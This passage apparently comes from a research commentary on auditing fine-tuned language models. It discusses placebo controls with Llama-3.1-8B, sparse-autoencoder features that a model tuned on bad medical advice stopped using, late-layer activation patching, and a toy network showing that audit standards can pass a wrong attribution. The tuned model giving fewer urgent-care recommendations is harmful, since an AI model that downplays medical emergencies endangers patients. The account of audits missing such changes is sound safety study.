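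The placebo was even more useful in a second example, with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to a prompt made the base model recommend urgent care significantly more often. The phrase had little effect on the model trained on bad medical advice, but it also had no significant effect on a placebo model trained on creative writing. The two effects differed by 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from −12.9 to 7.5, so the experiment gives no good reason to attribute the weaker response to the medical data.

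Ciaperoni and colleagues also show that an auditor who looks only at the tuned model can miss changes. They trained an SAE on activations from both versions of the Qwen model and listed the 20 features whose average activation had changed most. Eight of these had become less active, including features for confusion and for acute injuries. None of the eight was among the 20 most active features in the tuned model, so an auditor who started from that list would have missed them.

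This is partly true by construction, since a list of the most active features tends to omit those that training made less active. It still matters, because the model may give bad advice when a warning no longer appears. The labels are less convincing. Training apparently suppressed a feature for "acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures" and introduced one for "poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies". These overlap so much that the SAE may have split one concept between two latents.

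To get causal evidence, the researchers copied the base model's activations at the third-to-last layer into the tuned model. Recommendations of urgent care rose from 10.8 to 22.6 per cent, while the same patch at an early layer had no significant effect. But the state at such a late layer already contains whatever the earlier layers passed on, so patching it is much like copying v and d together in the toy network. The researchers had chosen this layer using a similarity measure. In three larger models, the same measure gave the last layer, where a patch would trivially reproduce the base model's answers. They then switched to another version of the measure, but still had to override its result for two of the three models.

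Training never altered v in the toy network, but a report that attributed the network's change to v and d could still satisfy all ten of these standards. It would name specific components, and patching them would reproduce the full change in one model and remove it from the other, on any input. None of the standards requires evidence that a component's own function changed. An auditor who also asked for a measurement of that change would find that it is zero for v on every input.
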